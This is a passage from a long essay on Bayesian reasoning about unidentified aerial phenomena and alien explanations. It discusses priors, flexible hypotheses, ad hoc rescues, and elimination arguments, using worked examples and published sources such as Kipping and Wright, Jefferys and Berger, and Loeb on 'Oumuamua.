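"Aliens did it" is a short sentence, but a listener needs a great deal of knowledge about living things, machines and motives to understand it. A computer program that expresses the same explanation must include that knowledge. It must also specify the probability of each possible observation, which the sentence does not.

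Suppose that the film could have shown any of 1,024 different tracks. A program for aliens who can do anything might assign every track the same probability, which gives the observed one a likelihood of 1/1,024. If the program instead specifies that the aliens fly exactly the observed track, the likelihood is 1, but picking out one track in 1,024 takes ten extra bits, which cuts the prior by a factor of 1,024. The product of prior and likelihood is the same in both cases. A real theory of alien flight could give a higher product if it picked out the track in fewer than ten extra bits.

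A short program for the laws of physics might produce many civilisations, just as it produces many stars, so the universal prior does not penalise a hypothesis merely for involving aliens. The extra length is needed to specify that one of those civilisations is here and behaves in this way. Rathmanner and Hutter also allow an observer to supply background knowledge and count only the bits that a hypothesis needs beyond it. Hypotheses about birds and aircraft then need few extra bits, because zoology and engineering already describe them. Hypotheses about exotic craft need more, because the background knowledge contains no corresponding description.

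Rathmanner and Hutter claim that this approach formally solves the problem of new hypotheses. Solomonoff's list contains every hypothesis a computer could express, so no reasonable one can be missing. A hypothesis that somebody thinks of only after seeing the evidence gets the weight 2^(−K(H)) it had all along, and the evidence updates it in the usual way. A hypothesis that merely copies the data into its program gets a very low weight if the data are complicated. Their example is Copernicus, whom they wrongly credit with replacing a clumsy system of epicycles (circles upon circles) with something more elegant. Copernicus kept both circles and epicycles, and Kepler later replaced them with ellipses. The rule is still useful, because it stops people from choosing a new hypothesis's prior to suit data they have already seen.

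This prior does not help an observer who has failed to think of the right explanation. No program can calculate K for every hypothesis. An observer who finds a short program for H knows that K is at most that program's length, but usually can't prove that no shorter one exists. The sum over all hypotheses can't be computed either, so any real calculation covers only some of them. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that leaving hypotheses out does not change the priors of the others. But it does change their posteriors, as it did for the observer who forgot about fast conventional craft, and a well-defined weight for C would not have prevented that.

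The weights also depend on the programming language. For any string of data, there is some universal computer on which its shortest program is one bit long, because the designer has in effect built the data into the machine. Rathmanner and Hutter exclude such machines as unnatural, but they acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous definition of a natural one. Between two ordinary languages, K can differ by up to the length of a program that translates one into the other. If the translator is 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters, the weights can differ by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, which is much larger than the factors usually at issue in disputes about aliens.

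Rathmanner and Hutter answer that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. They give a theorem for a predictor that uses the universal prior on an endless sequence generated by some definite program. The predictor's total error cannot exceed about 0.69 times the program's length in bits. This is a strong guarantee for an endless sequence, but a million-bit program allows a total error of about 690,000, and the observer has only one film. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest treating all of science as earlier data, which would make the sequence very long, but nobody has encoded science that way. The theorem also concerns only predictions, so it doesn't help to choose between explanations that predict the same things, as telepathy and deception did for Mrs Stewart's cards.

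Before calling an explanation simple, an observer can usefully ask how much they would have to add to it for it to predict anything.

### Dividing the probability evenly

The principle of indifference assigns equal probabilities to all the possibilities when there is no reason to favour one of them. It works for a die because everybody agrees that it has six faces. For the filmed object, X would have a probability of one half if the options were "exotic" and "not exotic", but one third if they were N, C and X. Splitting exotic craft in the second list into alien probes, time machines and visitors from another dimension would raise their total probability to three fifths without any new evidence.

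Indifference has the same problem with measured quantities. At the angular speed in the example, the object is supersonic only if it is more than about 3.4 kilometres away. Suppose the observer knows only that it is between 100 metres and 4 kilometres away.

| What the observer treats as equally probable | Chance that the object is supersonic |
|---|---|
| Equal intervals of distance | 15% |
| Equal volumes of air within the camera's view | 39% |
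| Equal ratios of distance (100 to 200 m, 200 to 400 m and so on) | 4% |

All three choices sound neutral, but the second assumes that the objects are scattered evenly through the air, which the observer has not checked.

Rathmanner and Hutter give a more extreme case. Somebody draws a ball from an urn 1,000 times, putting it back each time, and every ball is black or white. If every number of black draws from 0 to 1,000 is equally probable, the chance that all are black is 1 in 1,001. If every sequence of colours is equally probable, it is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The number of categories also affects the result. An observer who is indifferent about the proportion of ravens that are black expects it to be a half. If the observer records non-black ravens as either white or coloured, and is indifferent among all the possible mixtures, the expected proportion falls to a third. The principle fails altogether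 with an infinite list of possibilities, because each one would have to have a probability of zero.

Hanson's fourth step depends on this choice. He defends his 10% by pointing out that human societies often behave in ways that are hard to explain, so nobody should be confident about what aliens would do. But ignorance can equally well support a much lower figure. If the options are to hide, to announce themselves or to be half visible, someone who knows nothing about aliens would give each a probability of about a third. If an unknown civilisation might do any of thousands of things, and being half visible in just the way people report is one of them, the same person would give it a tiny probability. Anyone who wants a particular figure has to say which goals would lead aliens to behave like this and how common those goals are likely to be.

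### The case for a higher prior

Lane argues that almost any civilisation would want to survive and gather information, whatever its other aims. He infers that it would send hidden, self-copying probes to find and watch possible rivals. At a hundredth of the speed of light, the probes could spread from the centre of the Galaxy to its edge in about five million years. Most planets that could support life are far older than that, and their median age is about two billion years greater than the Earth's.

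On his account, the prior for aliens on Earth depends on whether the Galaxy has had more than a trivial number of civilisations, whether at least one of them adopted this strategy, and whether its probes have arrived. He thinks the last two are highly probable, so the prior is roughly the chance that civilisations are common. He cites an estimate that about three million could have arisen in the Galaxy, but the estimate assumes that life appears on suitable planets and becomes technological within five billion years.

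Lane is right about several things that sceptics tend to pass over. An alien probe could arrive here without breaking any known law of physics. Many people who call the idea absurd are picturing large ships with crews, and most of their objections don't apply to a small probe. Lane is also right to reject a prior of zero, as Earman did for miracles.

But Lane's three factors give the probability that aliens are here, while he sets out to defend the hypothesis that they are responsible for one or more UAP reports. The prior for that hypothesis needs a further factor, much like Hanson's fourth step, for the chance that hidden probes are sometimes seen. Lane suggests that the aliens might make mistakes or show themselves to test a country's defences. Both are possible, but he gives no reason to think either is probable. He also gives no number for the second factor, which depends on the motives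 of beings that he says we can know very little about.

Lane also makes an error in updating. He considers an old sighting that could only have been either secret human technology or aliens, and initially gives secret technology a 99% chance. He assumes any secret technology would become public within 30 years, with the chance of disclosure rising steadily until then. If nothing has come out after 20 years, he multiplies 99% by one third and gives the rest to aliens, which raises their probability from 1% to 67%. But he should have multiplied the odds of secret technology by one third, from 99 to 1 to 33 to 1, which gives aliens a probability of about 3%. Even after 29 years without disclosure, their probability would be only 23%. These figures assume there is no third explanation, such as a faulty report.

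### What extraordinary evidence means in odds

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Earman's condition for miracles makes the maxim exact for any kind of evidence. For a hypothesis to be more probable than not, its Bayes factor against all its rivals taken together must exceed the prior odds against it. For the hypothesis to be 95% probable, the Bayes factor must be 19 times those odds.

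| Prior | Bayes factor needed for 50% | Bayes factor needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 171 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | about 1,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10,000 | about 190,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 10 million | about 190 million |

"Extraordinary" therefore has to mean improbable, not merely exciting or strange. Dull measurements are enough if nothing except the hypothesis could easily have produced them, but a spectacular video isn't enough if birds could have produced it too.

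Lane accepts the maxim for claims with very low priors, such as goblins in the attic. He denies that the prior for aliens is that low, and asks only for solid evidence. If the prior were 1 in 10, he would be right, because a Bayes factor of 9 would make the odds even. So the disagreement is about the prior, not the maxim.

Ćirković rejects the maxim itself. He holds that claims about aliens need as much evidence as any other scientific claim, such as a claim about the Higgs boson. A claim's cultural strangeness should make no difference, but scientific claims need different amounts of evidence because they have different priors. The standard for the Higgs boson was also high. Physicists announced it only when the chance of a background fluctuation as large as their signal was below about one in three million, although many of them had expected the particle for decades.

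Another response is that nobody knows the prior for aliens, and the philosopher Christopher Cowie treats it as unknown in discussing 'Oumuamua. Someone might say only that it lies between one in a quadrillion and one in two. Giving that range is more candid than giving a single figure, but anyone who has to bet on the hypothesis, or decide whether to pay for an investigation, still needs a single figure and will in effect use the average over the range. If every power of ten in the range is equally probable, the average is about 1.5%, and nine tenths of it comes from values above 5%. If the top of the range is one in a thousand instead of one in two, the average falls to about 1 in 28,000. The average therefore depends almost entirely on the largest value the person is willing to take seriously.

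It is often easier to ask how high the prior would have to be to change the conclusion. For the filmed object, the apparent speed and the missing boom together multiply the odds of a silent exotic craft (X), against N and C combined, by about 44. If we ignore unlisted explanations, X is more probable than not only if its prior is above about 2%. Someone who starts with a prior of 1 in 10,000 and someone who starts with one in a billion can therefore agree that the object was probably ordinary.

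Better evidence could end that agreement. Suppose a second camera confirmed the distance, ruling out N. X would then have a probability of about 2% with a prior of 1 in 10,000, but nearly 70% with a prior of 1 in 100. It would then be worth arguing about the prior, and about whether a silent supersonic craft of some conventional design was as improbable as the table assumed.

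## Explanations flexible enough to fit any observation

The silence on the ground could lower the probability of an exotic craft to about 0.02% or raise it to about 0.45%, depending on whether such a craft would make a boom. To get a single figure, an observer has to decide how likely an exotic craft is to be the kind that makes one. This is also why a hypothesis that could account for anything gains little support from what people actually observe.

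### Averaging over the versions

"An exotic craft" covers many more specific hypotheses, some with loud craft and some with silent ones. The likelihood of a broad hypothesis H is the average of its versions' likelihoods, with each version weighted by its share of H's prior probability:

P(E | H) = P(version 1 | H) × P(E | version 1) + P(version 2 | H) × P(E | version 2) + …

Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood. If the versions differ in a continuous quantity, such as the craft's top speed, the sum becomes an integral.

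Bayesian Spectacles' *Ockham's Razor with Polyhedral Dice* illustrates the effect. Somebody rolls a die with 6, 12 or 60 sides and reports a 5. All three dice could produce a 5, but with probabilities of 1/6, 1/12 and 1/60, so the roll favours the six-sided die over the sixty-sided one by ten to one. The sixty-sided die can produce every number the others can and many more, so each number is less probable.

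The probabilities that a hypothesis gives to all the possible outcomes must add up to one, so a hypothesis that could produce anything can't make everything probable. People easily forget this after the event, when they can imagine a version of the hypothesis that fits the facts perfectly. Roberts and Pashler warn scientists against a similar mistake in *How persuasive is a good fit?* A close fit between theory and data doesn't show which results the theory could not have fitted, and it might have fitted any plausible result. X could explain a silent object if just one version of X would lead to it, but X predicts a silent object only if most versions would.

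Suppose that a tenth of exotic craft would be silent, and that the rest behave like fast conventional craft (C), which have a 5% chance of producing no report of a boom. Ignoring false reports, the probability of no boom under X is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145

The silence then lowers X from about 0.09% to about 0.065%. The slow nearby object (N) still ends at about 80% and C at about 20%.

Silence is nearly three times as probable under X as under C, so it favours X over C. But it is about seven times as probable under N as under X, so it favours N over both and lowers the overall probability of X.

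An observer might instead reason that, since nobody heard a boom, an exotic craft would have to be silent, and then treat silence as certain under X. That gives X a probability of 0.45%, about seven times too high, because the observer has used the silence twice, first to choose a version of X and then to support it. According to LessWrong's *Problem of Old Evidence*, Bayesians typically avoid such problems by treating every hypothesis as if it had been there from the beginning and judging it on all the evidence. The silent craft then starts with a tenth of X's prior, or 0.00001, and ends at about 0.045%. Loud exotic craft account for the other 0.02%.

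The share of one tenth is only a guess, but the observer can try others.

| Share of exotic craft that would be silent | X after the silence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02% |
| A tenth | 0.065% |
| Half | 0.23% |
| All | 0.45% |

If the share is above about a sixth, the silence raises the probability of X instead of lowering it. Someone who already believed that all exotic craft are silent can justifiably give X a probability of 0.45%, but must also accept that a report of a boom would have cut that probability to about 0.001%.

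The original figures were also too favourable to X because they took into account only that the object seemed supersonic, and a vague description of the evidence can hide how little a vague hypothesis predicts. Suppose that an exotic craft is equally likely to fly at any speed up to 20 kilometres per second, while half of fast conventional craft fly at speeds spread evenly between 340 and 740 metres per second and the rest fly more slowly. Knowing only that an object is supersonic would then favour X over C by about two to one. But a measurement of 400 metres per second, accurate to within 10, has a probability of 0.1% under X and 2.5% under C, so it would favour C by 25 to one.

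### An adjustable theory of Mercury's orbit

Astronomers in the early twentieth century had to choose between a precise theory and a flexible one. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, and Newton's theory could not account for about 41.6 arc-seconds of this movement per century. (An arc-second is 1/3,600 of a degree.) Einstein's general theory of relativity predicted 42.9 and had no quantity that could be adjusted to change the result. Some astronomers kept Newton's theory but proposed an unseen planet, a ring of matter or a slightly flattened Sun, or changed the exponent in the law of gravity from 2 to a number very close to 2. Each proposal contained a quantity they could set to match the observed figure exactly.

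In *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, Jefferys and Berger (1992) compare Einstein's theory with a "fudged" Newtonian theory that stands for all these additions. They assume that the fudged theory could have produced a discrepancy in either direction, with small discrepancies more probable than large ones, and represent this by a bell curve centred on zero. They set its standard deviation at 50 arc-seconds because a much larger effect would have visibly disturbed the other planets. The measurement had a standard deviation of about 2 arc-seconds.

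The probability density at 41.6 is 0.16 under Einstein's theory and 0.0056 under the fudged one, so the measurement favours Einstein's theory by 28.6 to one. The best version of the fudged theory fits slightly better than Einstein's, with a density of 0.20, but most of the many other versions predicted values far from 41.6.

The width of 50 arc-seconds is a judgement, so Jefferys and Berger tried every other width. A narrower curve makes a value as large as 41.6 improbable, and a wider one spreads the probability over more values. Whatever the width, the Bayes factor in favour of the rival theory never falls below 27.76. If the shape can vary too, the factor is still at least 15 for any curve that is symmetric about zero and declines on both sides. The measurement therefore favours the rival even without an exact account of what the flexible theory predicts.

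A flexible theory does better when the precise one is wrong. If astronomers had measured 36 arc-seconds with the same accuracy, the calculation would have favoured the fudged theory by about twelve to one.

In *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, the physicist David MacKay describes an explanation's marginal likelihood as the likelihood of its best-fitting version multiplied by an "Occam factor", which is small if most versions fit badly. For X and the silence, the best version has a likelihood of 1 and the Occam factor is 0.145. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who runs the blog, replied that he almost always wishes he were fitting a bigger model than the one he is using. The two views are compatible because spreading probability over outcomes that did not occur lowers the marginal likelihood, and a model with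 many parts can still make precise predictions.

### Searches that any result would pass

In *Deconstructing Alien Hunting*, the astronomers Kipping and Wright (2023) identify three difficulties in searching for alien life or technology. The first is *unbounded explanatory capacity*, which means that sufficiently advanced aliens could account for any observation, from the layout of the universe to a door that swings at night. The second is *unbounded avoidance capacity*, which means that sufficiently elusive aliens could account for any failure to find them. The third is *incomplete natural understanding*, which means that even after scientists rule out every known natural cause, the real cause may be a natural one that nobody has discovered.

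Kipping and Wright show what these difficulties do to an experiment. Suppose that astronomers examine a target, such as a planet, and classify the result as positive or negative. Let t be the probability that they detect the phenomenon if it is there, and c the probability that a confounder produces a positive result whether or not the phenomenon is there. If the phenomenon occurs in a fraction f of targets, then

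P(positive) = c + (1 − c) × f × t

If the phenomenon never occurs, f is 0 and the probability is c. If it sometimes occurs, f could be anything up to 1. Kipping and Wright treat all these values as equally probable, so the average of f is one half, and the marginal likelihood of a positive result is c + (1 − c) × t/2. Dividing this by c gives the Bayes factor in favour of the phenomenon:

Bayes factor for a positive result = 1 + (t/2) × (1/c − 1)

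The same steps for a negative result give

Bayes factor for a negative result = 1 − t/2

With t at 0.9 and c at 0.01, a positive result multiplies the odds by about 46. With c at 0.5, it multiplies them by only 1.45. If c is 1, every target gives a positive result whether or not the phenomenon exists, so a positive result has a Bayes factor of exactly 1 and a negative result never happens. If t is 0, the experiment can't detect the phenomenon, and both Bayes factors are 1. Kipping and Wright call the experiment "impotent" in both cases, because nobody can learn anything from it.

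They then consider three ways to define a positive result in a search for aliens.

| Experiment | What counts as a positive result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A | Aliens could explain the data | Aliens could explain any data |
| B | No process without aliens could explain the data | Nobody knows every such process |
| C | No known process without aliens could explain the data | An undiscovered process may be responsible |

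"Without aliens" here covers lifeless nature and also all life that shares our origin, including human technology.

Unbounded explanatory capacity makes Experiment A impotent. Every result counts as positive, so c is 1. Unbounded avoidance capacity causes a similar problem for negative results. A probe that finds no life on the surface of Mars doesn't rule out life deep underground. If aliens could evade any search, t is 0.

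Kipping and Wright go too far when they add that the likelihood of the alien hypothesis approaches one for any phenomenon. The infrared film could have shown many different tracks, and their probabilities can't all be close to one. Somebody could almost certainly have called the track consistent with aliens, whatever it looked like. That verdict has a Bayes factor of 1. The track itself could still be evidence for or against aliens if anybody could say how probable each track would be.

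They also doubt that softer assumptions would rescue Experiment A. An astronomer can't justify setting t at 0.01, for example, because the right value depends on how evasive aliens are. The same objection applies to the assumption that a tenth of exotic craft are silent. But X stays below half a per cent across the whole range of values, so the practical conclusion doesn't depend on the guess.

Experiment B avoids assumptions about alien behaviour by looking for things that only aliens could do. Identifying these reliably would require knowing everything that nature and human technology can do. Nobody knows that, so the rate of confounders is unknown and may be high. Astronomers have several times considered aliens as the cause of a new phenomenon. In 1967, for example, they detected regular radio pulses that turned out to come from a previously unknown kind of star, now called a pulsar.

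Kipping and Wright recommend Experiment C, in which researchers can measure c and t for the known processes. A positive result shows only that something unfamiliar has happened. Researchers must then separately assess whether aliens or an undiscovered process is the more probable cause. The paper's "Alien Hunter's Criterion" limits how probable the undiscovered process can be if the evidence is to establish aliens.

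For UFO reports, even c is hard to measure. Measuring it directly would require putting witnesses where there are certainly no aliens and counting how often they report strange craft, but Kipping and Wright point out that no such place exists if aliens might be anywhere in the sky. Researchers could partly measure c by releasing balloons and drones and recording how witnesses describe them. This would show how often those objects produce strange reports, but it would not cover objects the researchers had not thought to release.

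### Blurred glimpses

If aliens fly around the Earth, they have apparently let people see them poorly for decades, but never clearly. The blogger dynomight, in *I still think it's very unlikely we're observing alien aircraft*, regards this as the main evidence against the idea.

Dynomight accepts that aliens could plausibly have reached the Earth and that many reports are hard to explain. If the prior probability of aliens is 50%, and a joint report by several pilots has a 9% probability if aliens are here and 1% if they aren't, the report raises the probability of aliens to 90%. But the absence of better evidence also counts. There is no sharp close-up video, no strange craft has flown beside a passenger jet in full view of hundreds of people, no local government has displayed a captured one, and no whistleblower who personally analysed one has come forward. Aliens would have to be "carefully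 calibrated" to give people every kind of distant glimpse but nothing better.

Dynomight doesn't put a number on this. Suppose the chance of having no clear record by now would be one in 50 if aliens were responsible for the reports, and 100% if they weren't. The odds of nine to one in favour of aliens then fall to about 0.18 to one, or a probability of 15%.

Blurred pictures of UFOs are hardly evidence for or against aliens, because birds and balloons near the limit of a camera's range will produce them whether or not aliens exist. In Reason's *That Fuzzy Blob Is Not a UFO*, Mick West says that UFO videos are blurry because a closer view shows that the object is not an alien spaceship. People can identify ordinary objects in clear pictures, so the unexplained cases are mostly unclear ones. The evidence against aliens is that no clear picture shows anything other than an ordinary object.

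One reply is that if aliens try to hide and usually succeed, most of their failures will be small, just as a person who tries to be punctual is late by two minutes more often than by two hours. Most sightings of their craft would therefore be near the limit of detection, even if the aliens did not calibrate how visible they were.

This is a good answer to the claim that aliens must be teasing us, but it explains the lack of clear pictures less well, because the limit of detection has moved. In *Szydagis' Rebuttal of the "Why no Good UFO Photos" Argument*, a discussion on the sceptical forum Metabunk, FatPhil asks how today's unresolved cases differ from older ones, given that modern equipment would easily identify many of the kinds of object that used to go unresolved. A craft that was barely visible to a camera in 1960 should be clear to a good one now. Cameras from the same period also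 differ, so an object that a phone can barely capture is well within the range of a long lens. For the explanation to work, the aliens would have to improve their concealment as cameras improved, and make their mistakes mostly in front of cameras that could only just detect them.

The strength of this argument depends on the chance that somebody would have taken a clear picture. Phone makers design their cameras mainly for nearby subjects, and most phones will take a poor picture of a small object several kilometres up. There are enough cameras for the lack of clear pictures to be significant evidence against craft that often come close, but not against craft that appear rarely and far away.

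Dynomight compares the aliens with Bigfoot, the large ape-like creature that some people report in North American forests. Hikers now carry cameras everywhere, and none of them has filmed a Bigfoot close up. A lack of close-up footage is weaker evidence against aliens than against Bigfoot, because aliens might follow developments in camera technology and adjust their behaviour, which an ape could not do. But the aliens' ability to avoid cameras doesn't explain why people have also kept the secret, since somebody with access to a captured craft could have leaked the evidence.

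A reader of the blog suggests that aliens might use camouflage that makes their craft look blurred and distant. The physicist Matthew Szydagis suggests that some UAP may be naturally fuzzy, and cites a list of their typical characteristics that includes "low observability". Either idea would make blurred pictures unsurprising. But such camouflage is only one of many technologies advanced aliens might have, and aliens who had it might just as well make themselves invisible. If fuzziness is a characteristic of UAP, a sharp picture should count against a case, and few supporters seem likely to accept that.

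Someone convinced that aliens cause the reports will reasonably conclude that the aliens like to stay half hidden, because few other aliens would fit the evidence. That conclusion is a posterior, and using it as a prior is a mistake. Anyone who then argues that we should have expected half-hidden aliens from the start, and that the lack of clear pictures is therefore no evidence against aliens, is counting the same evidence twice.

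In the example of the filmed object, silent craft made up 10% of X before the silence and 69% afterwards (0.1/0.145). An observer who put that 69% back into the original calculation would get a probability of about 0.31% for X, nearly five times the correct figure. Lane's argument that alien probes would have good reasons to hide doesn't rely on the missing pictures, so it could justify a larger share for well-hidden aliens from the start. But it also makes sightings less probable.

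### Gaps and rescues

Kipping and Wright compare the alien hypothesis with "God of the gaps" reasoning, in which people attribute to God whatever science can't yet explain. Isaac Newton suspected that God would eventually have to correct the planets' orbits, because the planets disturb one another. Pierre-Simon Laplace later showed that a large irregularity in the motions of Jupiter and Saturn reverses itself over about 900 years. Anyone who had treated that irregularity as evidence of divine correction should have become less confident in divine correction after Laplace explained it.

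People rarely reason this way. They become more confident in the flexible hypothesis each time a gap appears but no less confident when the gap closes, although the possible increases and decreases in confidence should balance on average.

Some observations will seem unexplained even when natural explanations are correct. In 10,000 observations, about ten will be events that had a one-in-a-thousand chance. Kipping and Wright note that a flexible alien hypothesis can seem credible then, because people never see it fail. Scientists could avoid this error if they knew how many outliers to expect, but that requires very accurate knowledge of rare events.

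The philosopher Karl Popper became suspicious of theories that never fail as a young man in Vienna. Popper (1962) recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler easily explained the case without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that he supposed Adler would now count this case as part of that experience too.

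In the same chapter Popper imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. An Adlerian could say that the first man needed to prove he dared to commit a crime, and that the second needed to prove he dared to attempt the rescue. Neither act is evidence for the theory unless the theory makes it more probable than its rivals do. The theory can't make both acts highly probable in the same situation, because a man in that situation can do only one of them.

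In his first book, quoted in Conjectures and Refutations' *Popper vs Conventionalism* (2017), Popper also acknowledged that people can protect any theory from refutation by adding an ad hoc hypothesis, an assumption made for that purpose. His solution was a methodological rule that forbids scientists to do this. A Bayesian doesn't need the rule, because adding the assumption multiplies the theory's prior probability by the probability the assumption already had, given the theory.

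A blanket ban would also have excluded a great success. In the 1840s the planet Uranus was not following the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and proposed an unknown planet. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens to explain why that can be reasonable. Let h be the main theory and a the auxiliary assumption, in this case that no unknown planet is disturbing Uranus. Suppose that the observation d is impossible if both are true, and certain otherwise. Then

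P(h | d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)]

Suppose Newton's theory starts at 90% and the auxiliary assumption that there is no undiscovered planet starts at 50%, and the two are independent. The observed path then lowers the theory only to 82% but the assumption to 9%, because the claim with less initial support loses more. If astronomers had been 99% sure that there was no such planet, the theory would have fallen to about 8%. That figure is too low, because it is calculated as if every alternative to Newton's theory made the observed path certain, whereas a vague alternative would have allowed many other paths as well.

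Le Verrier's planet was ad hoc, since he introduced it to solve this problem, but Worrall, a philosopher of science, calls it "content-increasing". Astronomers could use the rescued theory to work out where to look, and in 1846 they found Neptune there. Le Verrier later explained Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Vulcan was also testable, but nobody could confirm that it existed. Gershman concludes that a good ad hoc hypothesis differs from a bad one only in its prior and its likelihood. That seems right, although astronomers often couldn't tell which kind a proposal was until they had tested it by observation.

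Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, treats a theory and its added assumptions as a single package, so that scientists can compare its marginal likelihood with that of other packages. The hypothesis of an unseen planet made a specific pattern of disturbances much more probable. After nobody found enough neutrons, defenders of cold fusion proposed an "unknown nuclear process", which removed the prediction of neutrons without supplying another. This let the theory avoid refutation, but evidence could give it very little support because it then predicted so little.

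### When a vague idea is worth keeping

Scientists might lose good ideas if they dropped every hypothesis still too vague to test properly. Vogt (2021) defends such ideas in *The Value of Vague Ideas in the Development of the Periodic System* and quotes the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who thought chemistry would have stopped if physicists had frightened chemists into abandoning their inexact methods.

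Vogt's first example is the chemist William Prout's 1815 hypothesis that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. The Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius called the search for such multiples a fever. Better measurements soon produced exceptions, and the most awkward was chlorine, at about 35.5 times hydrogen's weight. In 1844 Charles Marignac suggested using half of hydrogen's weight as the unit, and in 1858 Jean-Baptiste Dumas suggested a quarter.

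Suppose chemists measured elements' weights in units of hydrogen's weight and counted a weight as a match if it was within 0.1 of a multiple. The table shows how often elements with random weights would match.

| Unit | Chance that one element matches | Chance that ten elements all match |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen's weight | 20% | 1 in 10 million |
| Half of it | 40% | 1 in 9,500 |
| A quarter of it | 80% | 1 in 9 |

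Ten matches would have been strong evidence for Prout's original hypothesis but almost no evidence for the last version, which most possible weights would have matched.

Yet chemists kept returning to Prout's idea for almost eight decades, and Vogt argues that testing it led them to measure atomic weights much more accurately. The idea was also partly right. Twentieth-century physicists found that atomic nuclei consist of protons and neutrons, which have nearly the same mass, and that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. This explanation also rescued a version of Prout's idea, but physicists could check it by separating the two kinds of chlorine atom, whereas nobody could isolate half a hydrogen atom.

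Prout's case is a reason to work on a vague idea, but not to believe it. There was more direct evidence for Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table. He used gaps in the table to predict eight undiscovered elements and the properties of several of them. When the discoverer of gallium reported its density, Mendeleev correctly replied that the figure should be higher.

*When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for alien explanations. It agrees that scientists should not rule them out in advance, but argues that a permissible hypothesis is not automatically a research priority. It recommends judging proposals by the quality of the data, the predictions they test and their expected scientific value. Some observations are worth making whatever the answer is. For example, astronomers analysed the light of the interstellar comet Borisov and discovered unusually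 large amounts of carbon monoxide, a finding that was valuable without any alien hypothesis.

A supporter can make a vague hypothesis testable by limiting it before the evidence comes in. *Imagining the Alien* (2026) points out that radio searches for aliens already depend on such limits. Searchers assume that aliens want to announce themselves, that they use technology like Earth's in the mid-twentieth century, and that people could understand their signals. A search that finds nothing is evidence against aliens that fit all three assumptions, but hardly any evidence against aliens that don't use radio.

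*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) limits what aliens can do by supposing that the Galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations, whose technology can advance only so far and depends on no unknown laws of physics. If a version of X accepted those limits and didn't include a craft specially designed for quiet flight, the craft would make a boom, so the probability of that version would be about 0.02% after no boom was heard.

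Saying in advance which observation would settle the matter also helps. In Scientific American, Avi Loeb proposes taking a megapixel image of an unusual object, detailed enough to show writing on a person-sized object a mile away. By the usual formula for a telescope's sharpness, that would take a mirror or lens about half a metre across and very steady air. The image would be a fair test only if supporters of the spacecraft explanation agreed beforehand not to interpret a clear picture of a balloon as a disguised spacecraft.

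Another way is to attach a rate to the hypothesis. *How much time do we have before catastrophic disclosure occurs?* (2024) assumes that exotic craft crash at a certain yearly rate, based on a review of crash claims, and estimates how soon somebody with a smartphone would film one. As a simpler example, suppose there is one crash a year and a 5% chance that somebody films each crash clearly. The chance of having no clear film is then 36% after 20 years and 8% after 50. A supporter could propose a lower crash rate, but only to the extent that the lower rate was already plausible before anybody started counting.

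## Arguing by elimination: the case of 'Oumuamua

Someone who can't say what an explanation predicts can still argue for it by ruling out the alternatives. The best-known statement of this method is Sherlock Holmes's maxim that once you have eliminated the impossible, "whatever remains, however improbable, must be the truth". Avi Loeb quotes it in his book *Extraterrestrial* (2021), where he argues that 'Oumuamua, the first interstellar object detected in the Solar System, was an alien artefact.

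### A rule that needs a complete list

Written out step by step, the argument is:

1. The true explanation is one of H₁, H₂, …, Hₙ.
2. The evidence rules out all of these except Hₙ.
3. Therefore Hₙ is true.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Holmes was also right that if both premises are certain, it doesn't matter how improbable Hₙ is, but the premises are rarely certain.

Even after the observer with the infrared film heard nothing, a slow nearby object (N) and a fast conventional craft (C) both remained far more probable than the exotic craft (X), because X was much less probable than either to begin with. The observer could easily misuse the second premise by ruling out N because it would rarely look supersonic and C because it would rarely go unheard, which would leave only X.

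Now suppose that the observer really can eliminate N and C, with a second camera and complete flight records. X must still compete with "none of these" (O), which had 99 times its prior. Ruhmkorff, a philosopher of science, gives the general limit in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*. If the evidence removes every listed explanation except H, and doesn't favour H over O, the probability of H can rise no higher than

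P(H) / [P(H) + P(O)]

For X, this is 0.0001/0.01, or 1%. Ruling out every other explanation on a list makes the last one probable only if the observer already thought it more probable than everything missing from the list.

Bas van Fraassen made a similar objection in 1989 to inference to the best explanation, the practice of accepting whichever available explanation accounts best for the evidence. He wrote that our selection "may well be the best of a bad lot" (quoted by Sterpetti and Bertolaso in *The Pursuit of Knowledge and the Problem of the Unconceived Alternatives*). A person who believes that the best explanation in a set is probably true must already believe that the set probably contains the truth. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997) add in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* that the objection would hold even if the best explanation were generally true,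 because people can choose only among the explanations they have thought of.

One reply is to complete the list by adding "none of the above". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) points out that this rarely helps, because "none of the above", like O, usually makes no definite predictions. Other philosophers accept the best explanation only if it is also good enough, but they don't agree on what counts as good enough. A more cautious version of the rule concludes only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its listed rivals. Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots*, argues that the objection defeats only badly formulated versions of the inference. That may be so, but Holmes's maxim is one of those versions, because it infers that an explanation is true from a comparison with only the other listed explanations.

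### How often do scientists miss a rival?

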